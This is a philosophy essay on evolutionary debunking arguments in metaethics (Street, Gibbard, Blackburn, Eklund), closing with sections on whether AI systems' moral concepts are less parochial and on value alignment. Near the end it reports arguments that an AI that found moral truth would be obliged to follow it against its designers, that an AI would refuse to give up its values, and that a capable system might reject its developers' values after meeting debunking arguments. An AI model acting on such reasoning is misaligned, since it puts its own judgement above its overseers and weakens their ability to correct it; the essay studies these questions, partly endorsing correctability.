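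This gives realists an answer to Street's question about why noticing moral truths would have helped our ancestors, since anyone who failed to notice what drives partners away would soon have had no partners. Sterelny and Fraser compare moral thinking to ancient astronomy. Ancient people were wrong about what planets are, but they could recognise particular stars and use them to navigate and track the seasons. Their beliefs were good enough to guide them flexibly because they responded to something real. By contrast, certain Amazonian tribes forbid pregnant women to eat fish that feed on other fish. The taboo protects the women from toxins, but people who follow it have not learned to recognise those toxins anywhere else.

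Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication. Some norms merely coordinate people, as conventions about word use do, and others may mark group membership. They also think that moral facts "depend on what we are like", that the best norms vary with a group's size and way of life, and that there may be no unique set of moral truths. So on their account many moral truths would serve needs that only some kinds of creature have.

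The weak part of the definition is "appropriately distributed". If it means fairly distributed, then Sterelny and Fraser have used a moral concept to define moral facts. They seem to mean a distribution that keeps cooperation stable, since people who get too little will stop cooperating. But the custom of giving the larger person two thirds is stable and wastes nothing, and Hart's slave society might last for centuries. They could answer that such arrangements are less stable than they look, because people resent them. This is probably true of human beings, but it would not help with creatures who never resented being the smaller partner.

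### Whether a shared need gives a shared concept

Simulated players come to demand five dimes without any concept of fairness. In a review of Skyrms's book, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) remark that bidding a half in such a game "has nothing specifically to do with ethics". Animals also share food and care for their young without concepts of fairness or duty. Needing to cooperate therefore does not by itself create a need for normative concepts. Creatures need those concepts when they also have to discuss how to cooperate, complain about one another and justify themselves.

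Creatures who share one of our needs might still meet it with a different concept. Imagine a people who settle every division by tossing a coin, with the winner taking everything. Nothing is wasted, and over a lifetime each person gets about half. They have a word, "fair*", which they use just as we use "fair", to approve of a division and to rebuke anyone who departs from it. They call it fair* when the winner takes the whole cake, but not when the cake is split equally, which they regard as a way of avoiding the toss. Their concept meets the need as well as ours does and has the same normative role, but it has a different extension.

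As with the two surgeons' "ought", someone could say that "fair" and "fair*" express a single concept, but this would not settle whether to toss a coin or cut the cake.

A shared need gives them some grounds for criticising each other. People who divide equally can criticise the mixed population of greedy and modest people, because everyone in it wants more cake and would get more if they all changed together. They have much weaker grounds for criticising people who toss coins. If the coin-tossers dislike risk, they have a reason to switch, but only because of their own wish to avoid it.

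Basing morality on the need to cooperate also leaves out those with nothing to offer. Hume accepted this in *Of Justice*, where he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. By that reasoning, Darwin's worker bees would owe the drones no justice, because drones have no stings and the hive no longer needs them once the queen has mated.

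## Accepting evolved concepts: constructivism and expressivism

Street, a constructivist, accepts that a worker bee who gains nothing by sparing a drone and feels nothing for him may have no reason to spare him, and she accepts similar conclusions about humans. She thinks natural selection helped to determine our reasons as well as our beliefs about them, so there was no independent truth for our evolved judgements to get wrong. Expressivists agree that our normative concepts come from a particular history, but most would still say that the worker does wrong to kill the drone, and that this would be wrong even if humans had evolved to applaud it. On either view, people can accept much of what worried Cobbe about Darwin and still keep their values.

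### Reasons that follow from what a person values

Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defends constructivism as a view about normative truth in general. Her version, Humean constructivism, starts from a person's practical standpoint, meaning everything that person takes to be valuable or to be a reason. On this view, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny by the standards of their other normative judgements.

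Selim Berker goes through Street's view step by step in his seminar notes, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013). Suppose a woman thinks she must get to Rome immediately and knows that she can only get there by plane. Street thinks that she cannot also believe, with all this clearly in mind, that she has no reason to board a plane. It follows from her own judgments that she has a reason to board one. She would have this reason even if she had not realised that a plane was the only way to get there, so on this view people can be wrong about their own reasons.

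People's values also conflict. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She does not know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street would ask which judgement is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values. Presumably she cares more about staying alive, so she should leave the chili.

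Beth can be wrong about the chili because she has deeper values that count against eating it. But on this view her deepest values cannot all be wrong together, because there is nothing else for them to match. Street compares our values, shaped by evolution, to a boat left to the wind and tides, and on her view the boat never had to reach a particular destination. She thinks antirealists can in this way reconcile the truth of our values with the nonrational causes that shaped them.

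Street says she gets her constructivism from thinking about what it is to value something, without assuming anything about what is valuable. Berker disagrees. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben must get to Rome, and he can only get there by plane. By Ann's lights, Ben has a reason to board a plane. It doesn't follow that he has one, since Ann may be wrong about what he must do. So when Street moves from what a person has reason to do by her own lights to what she really has reason to do, Street is assuming that a person's own judgements have an authority over her reasons that other people's judgements lack. That may be true, but it is a normative claim, and someone who thinks that certain things are worth doing whatever anyone thinks will reject it.

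### The coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who knows all the relevant facts and wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. If Street is right, this Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people for fun.

Street defends this consequence in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks it sounds worse than it is because we picture a human being. The historical Caligula presumably wanted company, admiration and safety, and a man who wants these has plenty of reasons not to torture people. Someone who lacked all such wants would be much stranger than any human tyrant, and it is less obvious that such a creature has reason to stop. A commenter on the blog exapologist (2013) notes that Street also asks us to set aside our intuitions about moral reasons, since these may differ from a person's reasons overall. We can still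 call what Caligula does cruel and immoral, and we have every reason to lock him up.

Some constructivists think they can avoid the consequence. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity, and therefore everyone else's too. If she is right, Caligula is wrong by his own standards. Walden describes this as a dispute about where correct normative judgements come from. Kantians look to practical reason as such, which is the same in everyone, while Humeans look to what particular people happen to care about. Others take a position in between, for example that some reasons apply to every social creature because of what it takes to live with others and evaluate things. Darwin's bees may be a problem for this position, because they are social and their way of living together involves killing their brothers.

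In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Street argues that nothing about how to live follows simply from being a creature that values things. Our reasons depend on the values we happen to have, and if we had started life with entirely different values, our reasons would have been different. Many people find this dismaying. Street replies that the dismay comes from looking for a standard that could not exist. We can question any of our values by relying on others, but if we set them all aside and ask whether the whole set is correct, we have not said what would count as correct. She compares this to asking whether the Empire State Building is taller without saying taller than what.

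This is a good answer to someone who fears that her values are arbitrary because no standard outside them supports them. People live happily with similar contingencies. A man who met his wife only because he caught a particular train doesn't love her any less when he remembers this. But he also doesn't think that men who caught other trains ought to love her. When we condemn Caligula, many of us think that he has a reason to stop regardless of what he cares about, and Street has to say that we are mistaken.

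### Whether antirealists face the same dilemma

Street's theory explains why people are mostly right about their own reasons. But people also have opinions about what others have reason to do, and on her view whether these are true depends on what those others value. In the second part of *Applications in Metaethics*, Berker argues that this brings her puzzle back. If all humans had inherited much the same values, their opinions about one another's reasons might mostly be true, though this is hard to reconcile with how much people disagree. Shared human values also wouldn't make people right about other species' reasons. If a worker bee cares only about the hive, a woman who thinks the bee has reason to spare its brother is wrong, and her human instincts will keep misleading her about the bee.

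The woman could instead find out what the bee values and work out what follows from it. To do this, she has to know that Humean constructivism is true, and Berker thinks that Street's case for it relies on normative intuitions, such as the intuition that we can live with her conclusion about Caligula. Selection may have shaped those intuitions as well. Berker also denies that Street's alien investigator could arrive at her theory regardless of its values. If an alien's deepest conviction was that a coherent Caligula has no conclusive reason to torture anyone, nothing in its standpoint would commit it to constructivism. In that case, not every valuing creature would have to accept constructivism.

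Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, concludes that for the most part we can't infer anything about the correct metaethical theory from evolution's influence on our judgements. Realists still have to rely on normative intuition to defend normative intuition, but he says in his notes that this circularity is no worse than the circularity in defending perception or induction.

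Graber (2012), in *Medusa's Gaze Reflected*, argues that evolution favours realists. Evaluative judgements could have helped our ancestors reproduce only if they responded to the right properties of the external world. Graber thinks this creates a dilemma for antirealists. If they cannot say which properties these were, they can't explain why the judgements were useful. If they can name some natural properties, they have given reductive realists the natural properties with which to identify value.

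The first half of this dilemma seems easy to escape, because Street does name such properties. For example, people who take having received help as a reason to give help are responding to something real. The second half depends on assuming that the properties our judgements respond to also make them true. But the inclination to treat outsiders worse also responds to a real property, being an outsider, and hardly any realist would conclude that this property makes someone deserve worse treatment. Graber's realist needs a way to tell which of the properties that selection made us notice are valuable, and Street would ask where that method comes from.

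*Evolutionary Debunking, Realism and Anthropocentric Metasemantics* offers a different reason to doubt that evolution favours antirealism. It distinguishes what a word refers to from what makes it refer to that thing. For example, human eyes may settle which surfaces count as green, but a leaf would reflect light in the same way if nobody had eyes. Similarly, our evolved attitudes might settle which property we call "good", although things would have that property whatever our attitudes were. A realist who says this can explain why our beliefs about goodness are often true, and so escape Street's scepticism. But she would face the problem of rival concepts, because creatures with other attitudes would presumably call a different property "good".

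### Norms, plans and coordination

Schwartz and Velasco (2019) think the status of constructivism is unclear mainly because constructivists have not clearly explained what words like "reason" and "ought" mean. Some philosophers classify the view as a kind of expressivism. Expressivists, by contrast, begin with what people are doing when they use such words.

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard proposed that normative thought evolved to help people coordinate. Many animals coordinate through regular patterns of behaviour, as when one of two rivals backs down. Humans also talk about what to do in situations they are not in, and these discussions move them towards shared norms, which they then tend to follow. Gibbard says that a person accepts a norm if she is disposed to avow it in such discussions and to be guided by it. He distinguishes this from being in the grip of a norm, using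 the example of the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many people obeyed an experimenter who told them to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks. They accepted that it was wrong to hurt the other person, but they were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation.

On this account, to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. To call an act morally wrong is to say, roughly, that it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with her. The two feelings fit together because guilt tends to make people apologise, which calms anger. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard gave a simpler account in terms of plans. Someone who concludes that she ought to leave now is settling on leaving as the thing to do, not describing a special fact about leaving. *Normative Judgments, Motivation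 and Evolution* draws on that book and argues that people could not have planned and cooperated well, in hunting or in farming, without concepts that let them shape their motives by making judgements.

Like Joyce's account, these concern the origin of the concepts themselves, but Gibbard does not share Joyce's doubts about them. If an *ought* judgement is more like a plan than a belief in a demand, it makes little sense to ask whether it would have evolved without a matching fact. Nobody thinks an intention to go to Rome is defective because natural selection gave people the ability to form intentions without checking them against independent facts about where to go.

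But people call moral judgements true and false, and think cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Quasi-realists are expressivists who aim to show that they are entitled to say such things. Simon Blackburn is the best known, and Gibbard has moved in the same direction.

### If we had evolved to approve of cruelty

Blackburn denies that an expressivist has to say that people raised like Darwin's hive-bees would really have a duty to kill their brothers, even though they would think they did. That conclusion may seem to follow if morality depends on our evolved attitudes, but it is itself a moral claim, and to accept it would be to approve of killing brothers in those circumstances. We judge a world in which people have evolved to enjoy cruelty by the attitudes we actually have, and we find it a nasty place. So Blackburn says that cruelty would still be wrong there.

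Gibbard says the same thing in terms of plans. Someone can plan now for a situation in which she would plan differently. A man who knows he becomes reckless when drunk may give his car keys to a friend and ask her to keep them whatever he says later. In the same way, a person can plan now not to be cruel, even in a situation where she has come to see nothing wrong with cruelty. That is what she means when she says the wrongness of cruelty doesn't depend on what she thinks.

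Street argued in *Mind-Independence Without the Mystery* (2011) that quasi-realists cannot avoid her dilemma and still say everything that realists say. She describes two people with very different values, Ann and Ben, who agree that some things are right or wrong independently of what anyone thinks. If quasi-realists can make sense of this agreement, she argues, they also believe in an independent normative truth, and her dilemma applies to them too. If they say that selection pushed our judgements towards that truth, since it made us value sympathy and sympathy is good, they are relying on the very judgements in question. If they say it didn't, they should be sceptics. They can avoid the dilemma by no longer claiming that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks, but then they give up a claim that realists wanted to make.

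Blackburn replies that Street has misunderstood what Ann and Ben agree about. Ben might think it would be wrong to kick dogs for fun even if everyone approved, while Ann might think it would be fine even if everyone disapproved. They agree only in that each accepts some claim of this form. Blackburn compares them to two people who agree that John said something true at breakfast but have different remarks in mind. On his view, neither Ann nor Ben has to believe in an object called the truth that might lie completely beyond human reach.

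Blackburn thinks that the only way to find out whether evolution pushed us towards moral truth is to take particular moral judgements and see how we came to make them. He is practically certain that happiness is better than misery, and he supposes that evolution and culture led him to this belief, so in this case they led him to a truth. He would say the same about sympathy, but not about every inherited tendency, since people regret some of theirs. He thinks Street's demand for something more is like the old sceptical argument that because our senses sometimes deceive us, they might always do so.

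Gibbard's reply to Street, *How Much Realism? Evolved Thinkers and Normative Concepts* (2011), similarly distinguishes tempered from vast realism. A tempered realist holds that normative truths exist and don't depend on our accepting them. A vast realist holds that these truths might be anything at all, and might be out of reach of any evolved thinker. Gibbard thinks quasi-realists can say what the tempered realist says, and that Street's argument works only against the vast realist.

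Blackburn also argues that Street's objection applies to her own theory. She allows people to correct some of their values in the light of others, so she must agree that an act can be wrong even though a group approves of it. If that is enough to raise the dilemma for Blackburn, it is enough to raise it for her. Street can answer that she measures the group's mistake by its own deeper values, which are accessible to it, while Blackburn measures it by his values, whatever the group's are. They really disagree only about people whose deepest attitudes have changed too, like the coherent Caligula. Street thinks that Caligula has reason to go on, and Blackburn can say that he doesn't.

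But a bee could reply to Street exactly as Blackburn does. She could say that killing drones would be a duty even if bees had evolved to love their brothers. When she imagines a hive like that, full of idle males eating the winter stores, she is appalled. Blackburn would say that she is wrong, and she would say that he is, each for reasons that the other rejects. His reply shows that we can believe our moral judgements to be true without explaining how we came to track a remote realm of facts, but not that a creature with opposite values is in a worse position to believe the same of its own judgements.

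### Whether the foreign surgeon simply disagrees with us

The foreign surgeon who killed one patient to save five agreed that, in our sense of the word, she ought not to have done it. Expressivists such as Golub can reply that her "ought" means the same as ours, because it has the same role in settling what to do. So when she adds that she ought to have killed him, she is contradicting us.

Eklund argues that expressivism does not help the ardent realist, who wants reality itself to favour some ways of acting, though not because expressivists must deny that it could. R. M. Hare, whose view was close to expressivism, held that moral judgements prescribe actions, apply to all similar cases, and override other considerations. He tried to derive a version of consequentialism from these features alone. If he had succeeded, anyone who made moral judgements would have been committed to it, whatever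 their evolutionary history. But Eklund points out that we could still ask why anyone should make moral judgements rather than "moral*" judgements with somewhat different features.

Eklund considers three other ways in which expressivism might help.

- Expressivists can copy what realists say, as Blackburn does when he calls cruelty wrong whatever anyone thinks. But an ordinary realist can say this too, and the ardent realist wants more. It is not clear what more an expressivist would have to copy.
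- Gibbard writes about the "last ought before action", the question of what to do that remains when all the facts are in. Perhaps no one could think about how to act without a concept that plays this role. Eklund replies that all thinkers might need such a concept although their concepts refer to different things.
- Some expressivists think that to call a claim true is only to make the claim again. If "ought" and the foreign "ought*" both express approval, a person who approves of sparing the patient will say that she ought to spare him, that she ought* to spare him, and that both claims are true. So whatever she ought* to do will turn out to be what she ought to do. Eklund thinks this shows only that she uses both words to express approval, and not that reality is on her side.

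Eklund also asks why, on Golub's view, our claims would be the true ones. If the answer is simply that the world is that way, realists can give the same answer. If the answer is that moral inquiry makes claims true, different inquirers might reach different truths, which would not help the ardent realist. If they all reach the same truths, we need an explanation of why. He expects that explanation to appeal to the world or to the role of *ought*, which would bring back the same difficulties.

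Eklund seems right about the ardent realist, but expressivism changes the case. The surgeon was disturbing partly because she could accept everything we said and carry on killing. If an expressivist is right, to agree that she ought not to kill is to be against killing, at least to some extent. So when she seems to agree with us, she is only reporting how we use our word, and has not granted our point. We would then disagree with her about what to do, and could try to change each other's minds, whereas we would have nothing left to argue about if we were each speaking the truth.

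This advantage may not belong to expressivists alone. Critics of reductive realism, the view that normative properties are identical with natural or other descriptive ones, often object that it implies conflicting normative judgements can both be true. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can answer by making the same moves as quasi-realists, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If so, a naturalist such as Boyd might also be able to say that the surgeon disagrees with us.

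Eklund discusses another use of expressivism, which applies it only to the question of *what to do*, as Clarke-Doane and the philosopher Olle Risberg do. This would explain why a question seems to remain even once we know all the truths about what one ought and ought* to do. But it gives up the idea that reality favours one of the choices.

### Whether these views answer the charge

The two views have different implications for a worker bee who values only the good of the hive.

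| Claim | A Humean constructivist | A quasi-realist who opposes the killing |
|---|---|---|
| The worker has conclusive reason to kill the drones. | True | False |
| If we had evolved like bees, we would have conclusive reason to kill our brothers. | True | False |
| Humans who say that the worker has no reason to kill are mistaken. | True | False |

Both views make the thinnest normative concepts fairly general. If Street is right, any creature that values anything takes some things to be reasons. If Gibbard is right, any creature that has to settle what to do and can think about it in advance has a use for something like *ought*. The concept of moral wrongness is more local on Gibbard's account, because it involves guilt and anger, and a species without these feelings would have no use for it.

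Street's view also seems to leave no room for Alternative. Humans and bees apply the same concept of a reason by the same rule, and they have different reasons only because they value different things, as "home" picks out different places for different people. But the rule itself could have been different. When someone's values conflict, Street gives priority to those she holds most strongly and centrally. Another community might give priority to the values a person shares with her neighbours, and call the result her "reasons". If Beth's neighbours all thought that refusing food was shameful and a long life was nothing special, they would tell her to eat the chili. Street would answer that a person is, in an important sense, her own deepest values, and that we were asking about Beth's reasons. Berker thinks this answer rests on another normative intuition, which the neighbours may not share.

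Street accepts that our values are unprivileged but denies that this matters. A quasi-realist can deny that they are unprivileged, since she can sincerely say that our values are better than the bee's. But she says this as someone who already has our values. If the charge was that nothing could show a bee, by standards the bee accepts, that it is mistaken, she has not answered it. She would probably say, as Williams did of liberals and hierarchy, that she never needed to answer it.

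That is easier for someone with settled attitudes to say. A surgeon who has worked in both communities might be torn between sparing her patient and using his organs to save five others. Street would tell her to find out which she values more deeply. That may help if there is an answer, but if there is none, the constructivist has no further fact to offer her. The quasi-realist can at least tell her that killing him would be wrong, though someone from the other community can tell her the opposite with equal conviction.

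## Whether concepts learned or developed by AI escape the charge

Philosophers have compared humans with imaginary creatures, from Darwin's bees to the foreign surgeon, but AI systems are real, and some already answer questions about what is good or what someone ought to do. If a thinker without our evolutionary history came to share our normative concepts, that might show that the concepts are more than an accident of our species, depending on how the thinker acquired them. An AI system could learn them from human text and feedback, develop them under the pressures of its own training, or reach them by reasoning.

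### Learning concepts from people

A large language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, nearly all written by humans. Developers then train it further, often by asking people to compare two of its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls the first stage "pattern absorption" and the second "architectural instillation". The second also includes giving a model a written list of principles, which it uses to criticise and revise its own answers. She thinks human text carries the moral practices that evolution gave us, so a model could acquire something like a digital copy of the human moral sense.

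Concepts that a model acquires from human writing and feedback are at least as contingent in origin as ours. A model trained on text written by Darwin's imagined bees, who think it a duty to kill their brothers, would learn to call it wrong to spare a brother. Feedback adds further contingencies, since, as Sekatskaya points out, the people who compare answers are usually not experts in ethics and may prefer an answer because it sounds confident.

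Language models give us some reason to think that thinkers very different from humans can learn human concepts. If a model can apply *honourable* correctly to cases nobody has written about, then a thinker with no herd or family can learn to sort cases as a herder does. Williams would also want the model to imagine what the herders care about, and it may be no more able to do so than the Martian who sorts green things with an instrument. The model's use of *honourable* also doesn't show that it needs the concept, since it may use it only because the people it works for do.

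The best argument that learning from text makes concepts less parochial is that the text includes the ethics of many societies and centuries of people criticising one another's values. A model can therefore draw on more outlooks than any human reader could, and mistakes peculiar to one place may cancel out. This is a good reason to expect its concepts to be less tied to one culture, though the text is far from an even sample of humanity. But all the writers belong to one species, and combining their opinions cannot remove what they have in common.

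Human text is also consistent with different standards. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested which standards models use to judge whether someone did well to help or refuse to help another person. Two of the possible standards differ in only one case.

| What someone does | Image Score | Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a person with a good reputation | Good | Good |
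| Helps a person with a bad reputation | Good | Good |
| Refuses to help a person with a good reputation | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses to help a person with a bad reputation | Bad | Good |

Smaller and earlier models tended to judge by something like Image Score, while recent and larger ones often used Simple Standing. The standard could change drastically between versions of the same model family. These differences in what models call good don't show whether the models have different concepts or apply one concept differently, and the studies of human societies have the same problem.

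### Developing concepts in training

AI systems do not have to start from human text. In the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game, a speaker sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a hearer who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both earn a reward if the act suits the state. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* treats language as a signalling system of this kind, which players could develop by learning from rewards.

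In a signaling game with two states and two signals, two codes work equally well, and early accidents can decide which one the players adopt. So the code also has a contingent history, although not one that comes from human evolution. But the code is not yet normative, because a hearer who misreads a signal loses a reward and the speaker has no way to blame him for the mistake.

The best case for concepts that AI systems develop in training relies on convergent evolution. Sekatskaya notes that sharks and dolphins evolved streamlined bodies separately, because both have to move through water. She suggests that any sufficiently intelligent social beings might arrive at certain norms because they need them to cooperate and survive. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, since groups without it are likely to die out. If she is right, such norms would have contingent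 origins, but their purpose would not be limited to humans.

The hive is a problem for this example. Workers kill the drones in autumn and the hive survives, so a group needs at most a rule that protects its useful members. Sekatskaya limits her claim to societies in which cooperation remains mutually beneficial, so an AI system that no longer needed humans might be in the same position as the workers. More than one custom was stable in Skyrms's cake game, so convergence would favour having some concept of fairness, but not necessarily ours.

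Sekatskaya also asks why an advanced AI that could rewrite itself would keep a human-friendly moral sense. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, and she thinks an AI that identified with its values would likewise refuse to remove them. This is plausible if the AI has really made those values its own. But a worker bee would also refuse a pill that made her fond of drones, so a refusal shows only how much a creature's values matter to it.

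### Reaching concepts by reasoning

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes the ethics that designers build into AI from what Lu calls "AI's own ethics". Lu would credit a system with its own ethics if it met three conditions:

- It can work out which moral principles it should follow, and not only apply principles that people have given it.
- It intends to do what is right by those principles.
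- It can examine the principles critically and revise them when it finds an inconsistency.

Lu leaves open whether such a system would have to be conscious to be responsible for its actions or to have rights, but thinks no current system meets the conditions. A self-driving car avoids pedestrians because of rules that people programmed, and a language model produces moral judgements by predicting the next word.

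Sekatskaya rejects this kind of argument about language models. She thinks it confuses what a system is trained to do with how the system does it, since predicting text well may require something like reasoning. She seems right that the training goal does not settle the matter, because natural selection shaped human minds for reproduction and humans still reason about ethics. Whether a model can derive moral principles depends on its internal workings and on how it handles cases unlike those in its training.

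Lu compares borrowed ethics to Deep Blue and genuine ethics to AlphaGo. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive computation and human-written standards for evaluating positions. AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from human games, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. These programs found strategies that professional players then studied. Lu thinks that if an AI developed moral principles in a comparable way, and people could learn from them, the best explanation might be that the AI had an ethics of its own.

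The comparison with Go may show when a system has its own ethics, but it does less to show that those ethics would not be accidental. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can discover that a strategy is good without relying on anyone's opinion. Ethics has no agreed measure of success. If developers choose the reward, it reflects their own values, and if the reward is survival, the system is in much the same position as our ancestors were.

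Someone who thinks reasoning can escape its origins might compare ethics with mathematics. Sekatskaya points out that a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove a theorem correctly all reach the same result. If moral truths are like this, all three have a decent chance of agreeing about ethics too. She adds that an AI that found the moral truth would be obliged to follow it even if its designers had told it otherwise. Lu suggests more cautiously that humans and AI might converge because both can test their judgements against reasons, counterexamples and each other. Anyone could use these methods, whatever their origin.

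But Street's point about reflection also applies here. A system that tests its judgements for coherence needs some judgements to start with. If it learned them from human text, it starts with ours, and if rewards produced them, it starts with whatever the rewards favoured. Lu cites evidence that people from different cultures can reach similar ethical conclusions, but those people share a biology. The comparison with mathematics is no more reassuring if, as Clarke-Doane imagined, rival ethical theories can all be true, like rival geometries.

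An AI might still have an advantage over a human philosopher, because it could reason many times from different starting points, including those of humans, worker bees and people who toss coins for cakes, and see which conclusions it always reached. Those conclusions would not depend on the accidents of any one species. They might include Skarsaune's claim that pain is usually bad for the one who feels it, but probably not a verdict on killing the drones. But someone would have to decide which starting points to include and what counts as reasoning well from them, and those decisions are partly normative.

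Reasoning might instead lead an AI to concepts that humans cannot understand. Lu suggests that a superintelligent system could test new foundational principles and find kinds of value that people have never considered. Its concepts would be limited in uptake, since only minds like its own could grasp them. Lu argues that relativism would give people little help here. A relativist excuses another culture's judgements partly because she would probably have made them if she had grown up there, but nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligence. If the system were better than us at moral reasoning, we would have some reason to trust its conclusions, provided that its concepts were about what we call right and wrong. If it used a rival concept, ought*, its skill would only make it better at finding out what it ought* to do.

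### When agreement would be evidence

Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes separately, which is evidence that the shape is good for moving through water. Humans and chimpanzees both have fingernails, but this is much weaker evidence about what nails are good for, because both species inherited them from a common ancestor. Likewise, agreement between humans and AI about ethics is evidence that a concept is general only to the extent that they arrived at the concept independently.

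Suppose someone thinks a concept is equally likely to be general or peculiar to humans. A general concept is one that most intelligent creatures that cooperate would develop. Suppose also that an AI system developed without human influence would have a 90 per cent chance of arriving at the concept if it is general and a 10 per cent chance if it is peculiar to humans. Learning that such a system uses the concept should raise her confidence that it is general from 50 to 90 per cent. If the system instead learned from human text, it would almost certainly have acquired the concept in either case, so her confidence should hardly change.

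Agreement between humans and a model trained on human text is therefore weak evidence that a concept is not parochial. Disagreement might be more informative. If a model learned the concept of desert from millions of human sentences but came to reject it after long reflection, and its developers had not rewarded the rejection, its reasons would be worth examining.

A better test would use artificial agents that had never encountered human language. The experimenters would still choose the agents' surroundings and rewards, and if they rewarded sharing, they could learn little from the agents' approval of it. They would also have to recognise a normative concept. A signal would qualify only if the agents used it to complain about one another, accept excuses, and make sense of a dissenter, like the bee who says that killing drones is hively but wrong. It would not be enough for the signal to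 regularly precede sharing.

If agents like these did develop a concept like *ought*, that would be good evidence that the concept is not limited to humans. It would not show that their *ought* applied to the same acts as ours, or that anyone should be guided by it.

### Norms among language models

Researchers have begun to study whether groups of language models develop norms. In one experiment, randomly paired copies of a model each picked a word or letter, such as F or J. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if not. Each copy saw only the history of its own games and did not know it belonged to a larger population. The whole population nevertheless settled on one choice.

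Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models might just be repeating what they had learned from published research on such games. They showed a description of the game to fourteen models, ten times each. Most of the models correctly identified it as a coordination game in which it is best to repeat a choice that has worked, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

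In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli 2025), the experimenters answered that every model they asked assumed it was playing against a single partner. If the copies had stuck with their first successful choice, different pairs would have fixed on different words and the population would never have agreed. The experimenters also found that some choices won more often than others even when individual copies showed no preference, and that a small committed minority could overturn an established choice. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established choice without such a minority.

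The reply makes it unlikely that the models were reproducing an outcome they already knew. But generality requires more independence than this, since the models had learned from people what a partner, a reward and a game are. The experiment also does not test for normative concepts. Flint Ashery and colleagues define a convention as the outcome everyone expects when several actions would do equally well. A population can have one without anyone thinking it wrong to pick J.

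Punishment comes closer to the normative role. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models that talked to one another developed metanorms, which are norms about punishing those who fail to punish. The researchers controlled how bold and how vengeful the models were, the same two traits Robert Axelrod used in his well-known 1986 work on metanorms. That work may well have been in the models' training text.

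Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to separate norms from behaviour in *Behavior is Not Enough*. Twelve agents running on the same model played twenty rounds in groups of four. In each round an agent received 10 units and chose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group, so each unit contributed returned 0.4 to the agent and 1.6 to the group as a whole. In some versions, the experimenters asked each agent privately after every round what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable. They ran each version ten times with each of four small models.

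Asking these questions raised average contributions in all four models, by between 0.58 and 1.39 units. The agents also came to agree more, especially about what was typical rather than what was acceptable. In the version where agents could also talk and choose whom to play with, the standard deviation of their answers fell from 0.99 to 0.13 for what was typical and from 1.04 to 0.37 for what was acceptable. When an agent had contributed less than it called acceptable, its next contribution tended to rise, except with GPT-4o-mini, which did not answer the acceptability question about a quarter of the time.

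This is the best evidence here that a normative answer can guide what an artificial agent does, which is part of a concept's normative role, but it is weak evidence that the agents have a normative concept of their own. The experimenters supplied the idea of acceptability and fed each agent's answers back to it before its next decision, and Muralidharan and colleagues say they do not treat the answers as human-like mental states. The agents may only have been keeping their decisions consistent with their earlier answers, and even if they do have the concept, they learned it from humans.

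### Debunking arguments and the choice of values

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, ask how evolutionary debunking arguments affect AI developers' decisions about which values their systems should act on. According to the most ambitious argument, our values are deeply and irremediably mistaken. If it succeeds, nobody can even make a reasonable guess about which values to choose. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, does not help, because the judgement that it should do so comes from the same suspect source.

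Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are the least plausible. They also describe a milder worry, that reflection has guided our moral beliefs fairly reliably but they contain "parochial categories that only approximate the moral joints". In that case, an AI with our values would make some mistakes, but they might be tolerable.

This is reassuring only if our categories are close to the right ones, and the milder worry gives us no reason to think so. If there are no objective moral divisions, it is unclear what our categories could approximate. Rival concepts also cause trouble for telling an AI to promote whatever is good, because programmers who say "good" use the human concept. Bees who gave the same instruction in their own language might get a machine that kills drones.

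An AI might also apply these arguments to its own values. Dale and Saad expect capable systems to learn that humans chose their initial values, that natural selection shaped those humans, and that people often influence one another's values in ways unrelated to truth. A system that responds to debunking arguments could then reject the values its developers gave it, as children sometimes reject a strict religious upbringing. Hiding the arguments from the system would probably fail, since it could find them or work them out. Training it to accept every such argument would be worse, because even a poor one could then make a safe system dangerous. Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, and that people should be able to correct it later.

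Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. They illustrate it with three copies of GPT-4 that developers have trained to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever good they do) and a defender of common-sense morality. The developers show them invented evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The three then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The person does not exist, but the models are not told this. If any of them votes against the killing, the parliament does nothing. Dale and Saad admit that the approach suits only situations in which waiting is safer than acting, which rules out combat and highway driving.

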